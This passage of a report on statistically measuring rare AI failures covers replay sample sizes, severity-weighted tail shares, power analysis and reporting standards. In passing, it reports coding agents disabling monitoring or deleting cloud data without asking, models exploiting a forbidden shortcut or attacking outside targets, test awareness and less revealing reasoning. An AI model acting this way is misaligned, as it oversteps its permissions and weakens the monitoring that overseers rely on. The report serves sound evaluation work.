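According to OpenAI's summary, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The paper doesn't contain that figure, but it fits the sample sizes. In 200,000 conversations, a behaviour with that frequency would appear once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 600,000 conversations.

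For new kinds of misbehaviour, the paper gives a less sensitive limit of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, for the audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new behaviour after it had appeared ten times. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, so it would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times.

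On a service that sends a billion messages a day, failures below these limits can still be numerous.

| Frequency of the failure | Failures per day | Chance of appearing in 200,000 replays | Chance of appearing in 1 million replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 29,000 | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

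A failure just below OpenAI's stated limit could therefore happen almost 5,000 times a day, or 1.8 million times a year, without the method measuring it. Several kinds of failure could each happen this often. That rate might be tolerable for a trivial falsehood but not for working instructions for a weapon.

Measuring an improvement takes far more data than finding a failure. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from one in 200,000 to one in 400,000 would take about 7.4 million replays of each version, according to the formula Kaur used for red-teaming tests.

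More replays would help only with failures that past conversations can trigger. A new model may attract different users or have new tools, and attackers will adapt to it. Williams and colleagues also regenerate only one reply per conversation, so they can't see how the user would respond. However, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their early forecasts.

### Severe failures in coding work

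The replay can also measure severity if the grader scores it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Coding agents edit files and send commands to other systems, so running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI wants to forecast. A second language model therefore simulates those systems' responses, using a copy of the original code. In an earlier experiment, Williams and colleagues showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated run 50% of the time. The judge wrongly picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the code, the original conversation and records of past responses. For Astra the figure was 42.6%.

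OpenAI's monitor flagged mild misbehaviour in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra, a 30% reduction. Severe flags, for actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, fell 53%, from 73 to 34. Allowing for chance, that reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Of the reduction of roughly 3,200 flags, only 39 were for severe misbehaviour, a tail share of 1.2%. That share would reach half if one severe case counted as much as 81 mild ones. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such actions could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks.

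Two findings in the same card make the improvement less certain. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags when tasks where either model showed this awareness were excluded. That helps, but this filter can't catch tasks where a model recognized the test without writing so. Second, the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's.

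A deliberately difficult test showed a much larger difference between the models. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a forbidden shortcut to each. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra's score of zero didn't carry over to every hard situation. When UK AISI gave Astra other hard hacking problems in a simulated environment, without saying whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500.

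### Combining replays with difficult tests

OpenAI presents deployment simulation as a complement to red teaming and other targeted tests, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists the method alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. The results of these different tests can't simply be added together, because a random sample of conversations already contains some difficult ones.

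To avoid counting those twice, an evaluator can define a hard class in advance, such as all requests about weapons, and use the replay only for traffic outside it. For the hard class, the evaluator multiplies that class's share of real messages by the failure rate in a dedicated test.

Suppose one message in 10,000 is in the hard class, and a failure on one of these does 100 times the harm of an ordinary failure. Before an upgrade, an evaluator replays a million messages and finds 1,000 failures, four of them among the 100 hard messages. The evaluator sets those four aside and tests the model on 5,000 other hard messages. The model fails on 4% in this test before the upgrade and 1% after it.

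| Per million messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures, from the replay | 996 | 896 |
| Hard-class failures, from the test | 100 × 4% = 4 | 100 × 1% = 1 |
| Harm, in ordinary failures | 996 + 400 = 1,396 | 896 + 100 = 996 |

Harm falls by 400 units, and 300 of those come from the hard class, so the tail share is 75%. If the evaluator had left the four hard failures in the replay and also added the test result, the total before the upgrade would have been 1,796, with 400 units counted twice.

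The replay alone couldn't have established the improvement in the hard class. Even if nothing had changed, the new version would have had at most one of the five failures 19% of the time. The dedicated test recorded 200 failures for the old version and 50 for the new one, which leaves little doubt about the improvement.

This only works if the evaluator draws the hard messages at random from real traffic. Finding 5,000 of them would mean sorting through about 50 million messages, but the model would only need to answer the 5,000. OpenAI's existing difficult prompts wouldn't work, because OpenAI chose them based on earlier models' failures. Williams and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which evaluators oversample conversations likely to cause problems and then correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

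An invented scenario, such as the planted shortcut, has no known frequency in real use, so its failure rate can't go into the sum. The evaluator should report that rate separately.

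## What a report on tail performance should contain

An evaluator who has measured ordinary and hard cases separately still has to publish the results in a form others can check. Existing guidance helps, but it deals more with measuring a total than with dividing it between ordinary and hard cases.

### The RAVE checklist

The *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is the main guide to comparing a driverless fleet's crash record with a benchmark. Researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities wrote it, and RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist has 15 topics, divided into required or recommended items.

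Researchers must account for the major sources of uncertainty and support any statistical conclusion with a suitable test. If they use minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones, they must consider whether the causes differ, because a percentage fall in minor crashes doesn't imply the same fall in severe ones. The checklist recommends that they explain why they left out any outcomes or subsets, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

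It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Rates with the same denominator can also be added across crash types, which makes a breakdown much easier.

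No item covers choosing subsets before seeing the data, giving an upper bound where a fleet had no crashes, or calculating how much each subset contributed to an improvement. Adjusting for exposure is only recommended, although a change in the mix of trips can account for most of an apparent improvement.

Five Waymo researchers, including Scanlon and Kusano, have since warned in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that more data also means more subsets, and so more chances to report only the favourable ones. They advise companies to publish their benchmarks, planned outcomes and a power analysis before a fleet has driven far, and to fix the reporting period before analysing anything. They also discuss reporting by software version. This is the most direct way to measure an upgrade, but developers may replace a version before it has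 driven enough miles.

ISO's working draft of *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* covers crash records but leaves near misses and simulation to other standards. Evaluators will therefore need separate guidance on using those two methods to study the rarest crashes.

### Guidance on language model evaluations

Guidance on language models is less settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March.

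According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. Readers can regroup item results into scenario classes. The Princeton researchers also wanted NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, since an accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as the same failure. Their proposal would supply the severity term of the harm formula but not the exposure term.

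*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring and use power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items. But it doesn't cover the interpretation of results, and it also excludes red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which provide much of the evidence on rare harmful behaviour.

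The Network also advises evaluators to check an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample, but that isn't enough for rare failures. If a model fails in a rare scenario 100 times in a million conversations, a random sample of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of containing any of those failures. People also need to check a separate sample from the rare classes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

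Ordinary error bars also work badly when failures are few. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for research papers that warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. With one failure in 1,000 replies, the usual formula gives 0.1% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, while an exact interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. With no failures, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, even though the true failure rate could be above zero.

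### A report table for an invented update

A report can present tail performance in one table. The evaluator fixes the scenario classes before the test and states which form the tail. For each class, the table gives its exposure, old and new failure rates with 95% intervals, severity weight and contribution to the improvement. If a version had no failures in a class, the table gives an upper bound on its failure rate.

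Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and runs the old and new versions on separate random samples of a million conversations each. A failure is a reply that could cause harm. The severity weight is how severe a failure is relative to an ordinary one, and the last column is the fall in failures multiplied by that weight.

| Scenario class | Conversations | Old failures per 10,000 | New failures per 10,000 | Severity weight | Cut in harm |
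|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 989,000 | 2.0 (1.7–2.3) | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 1 | 99 (65 to 133) |
| Medical emergencies (tail) | 10,000 | 100 (81–122) | 90 (72–111) | 20 | 200 (−340 to 740) |
| Weapons (tail) | 1,000 | 0 (at most 30) | 0 (at most 30) | 20 | 0 (−60 to 60) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) | | 299 (−242 to 840) |

Ordinary failures fell from 198 to 99, and failures in medical emergencies fell from 100 to 90. Total failures fell 37%, from 298 to 189. Only 10 of the 109 failures removed were in the tail, so the tail share was 9%. If a failure in a rare scenario counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one, harm fell only 14%, from 2,198 units to 1,899, and the tail share was 67%.

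The 67% shouldn't appear in a headline, because it depends on a drop of ten failures that could be due to chance. If the update had made no difference in medical emergencies, a drop at least this large would still have occurred about a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 32% fall in these failures to a 20% rise.

The next table shows how the result depends on the weight. The intervals for the tail share use Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for the ratio of two uncertain numbers. Like the interval for the total above, they exclude uncertainty about the weapons class.

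| Weight of a rare failure | Change in harm | 95% interval | Tail share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −37% | −47% to −24% | 9% | −22% to 29% |
| 5 | −21% | −37% to −1% | 34% | −835% to 67% |
| 20 | −14% | −34% to +13% | 67% | No finite interval |
| 100 | −11% | −33% to +18% | 91% | No finite interval |

The developer can be confident that failures became less frequent, but if a rare failure counts more than about six times as much as an ordinary one, the developer can't be confident that harm fell. The interval for the tail share becomes meaningless sooner than the interval for harm because calculating the share involves dividing by the total reduction. When that reduction could be close to zero, the share could take almost any value. A report should therefore always give each class's contribution with an interval, but give the tail share only where the total reduction is clearly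 above zero.

The weapons row needs particular care because the test provides almost no information about what could be the largest source of harm. By the rule of three, the new version could fail on up to 0.3% of these conversations, or three in a sample of this size. If one such failure did as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, those three would add 3,000 units, more than the 1,899 from everything else.

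Beside the table, the report should state where the exposure figures came from and what period they cover. If users or attackers can try again after a refusal, the report should also give failure rates after several attempts. If the evaluator defines the tail by severity instead of by scenario, conditional value at risk (CVaR) can replace the rows for rare classes.

### How many trials a class needs

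A power analysis shows in advance which rows can support a conclusion. Suppose the old failure rate in a class is p and the update halves it. If each version gets n independent trials, an observed rate has a variance of about p/n when p is small. The variance of the difference between the old and new rates is then

p/n + (p/2)/n = 1.5p/n

The true difference is p/2. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, that difference has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

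p/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5p/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 6/p ≈ 47/p

A class with a failure rate of 1% therefore needs about 4,700 trials per version, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 4.7 million. A test for a fall alone needs about 37/p trials, which fits Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts for a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

Readers can also use the formula as a quick check, because 47/p trials produce about 47 failures in the old version and 24 in the new one. If the old version failed only ten times in some class, the test probably couldn't have confirmed even a halving.

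Smaller improvements take far more data to detect. If an update removes a fraction r of the failures, each version needs about 7.8 × (2 − r)/(r²p) trials. For the 10% fall in the example, that is roughly 149,000 medical emergencies per version, 15 times as many as the developer tested. Finding that many at their natural frequency would mean sorting through about 15 million conversations per version.

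The developer can reduce this number by giving both versions the same conversations, since differences between conversations then partly cancel. Related trials, such as variations on a few templates, increase it, and the intervals should then use clustered standard errors, which account for similarity within groups. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software library for analysing evaluation results, credits Miller (2024) with working out these standard errors for language model tests.

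### Objections to reporting by class

Results for small classes are noisy, so people may read meaning into chance if they are published. With 20 classes and no true change in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the 5% level. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of classes, which raises the sample size needed to detect a halving from 47/p to about 90/p. Such corrections can change conclusions. When *evalci* applied one to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

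The total is still noisy when a report leaves out the breakdown. In the example, the 14% fall in harm is uncertain because the medical row is uncertain, and a report that gave only the total would hide the reason. Evaluators can reduce the noise by merging similar classes before the test or drawing extra cases from the rare ones. They can also use mixed models, which draw on data from similar classes when estimating the failure rate of a class with few failures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies such models to benchmarks. These models pull the estimate for an unusually dangerous class towards the average, though, so the report should also show the raw counts.

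Developers might also choose classes that make their results look better. Suppose the developer in the example splits the medical emergencies into ten equal groups after seeing the results, and the true improvement is 10% in every group. There is about a 76% chance that failures will appear to have fallen by half or more in at least one group, which the developer could then announce. Fixing the classes before seeing the results prevents this.

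Even if a report's classes are fixed in advance, a developer can first run internal tests to learn which classes have improved and then choose those. The best safeguards are to keep the same classes from one report to the next, or to let an outside body choose them. Developers should also keep a record of every test item and result, so that an auditor can regroup them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that flawed comparisons of attack success rates were often impossible to correct afterwards without such records.

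If executives or regulators need one number to decide whether to release a system, they can add up the table's rows to get total harm. They can also use the table to recalculate that total for their own circumstances. Suppose a hospital buys the chatbot and half of its conversations are medical emergencies. In a million conversations, failures would fall from about 5,100 to 4,550, or 11%, so the 37% in the developer's announcement would be badly misleading for the hospital.

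The breakdown makes little difference to some decisions. The new chatbot looks at least as good as the old one in every row, so a developer choosing only between the two should probably release the new one. The breakdown matters more when someone must decide whether the chatbot is safe enough for a particular use, or where to direct the next round of safety work.

The hardest objection is that details of rare failures can help attackers. A report that gives a 5% failure rate for one kind of weapons request and 0.1% for the rest shows an attacker where to start. Waymo has a milder version of this problem. Its location data could compromise privacy and security, so it publishes mileage totals for small areas of the map instead of the routes of individual trips. Carmakers with nearly 70% of the US market have gone further in PARTS, a research partnership with the government. According to Scanlon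 and colleagues, they give their data to a third party, the MITRE Corporation, and the partnership publishes joint results under rules that protect each company's identity.

Language model developers could do something similar by publishing rates for broad classes and giving the detailed results to a government institute or an independent auditor. The prompts for dangerous classes should stay private anyway, because a model that has trained on them may score better than it would on new ones. This limits how many full transcripts developers can publish, although the Princeton researchers favour publishing them because reading them can reveal failures that a final score misses.

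Keeping weak classes secret also protects less than it seems to, because a determined attacker can often find them without a report. FAR.AI's testers broke two leading models for under $300 each. If a weakness would be hard to find and could cause mass casualties, a developer has good reason to withhold even the rate until it has fixed the problem. The developer should then state in the public report that it has left out a class, so readers don't mistake the remaining rows for the whole risk.
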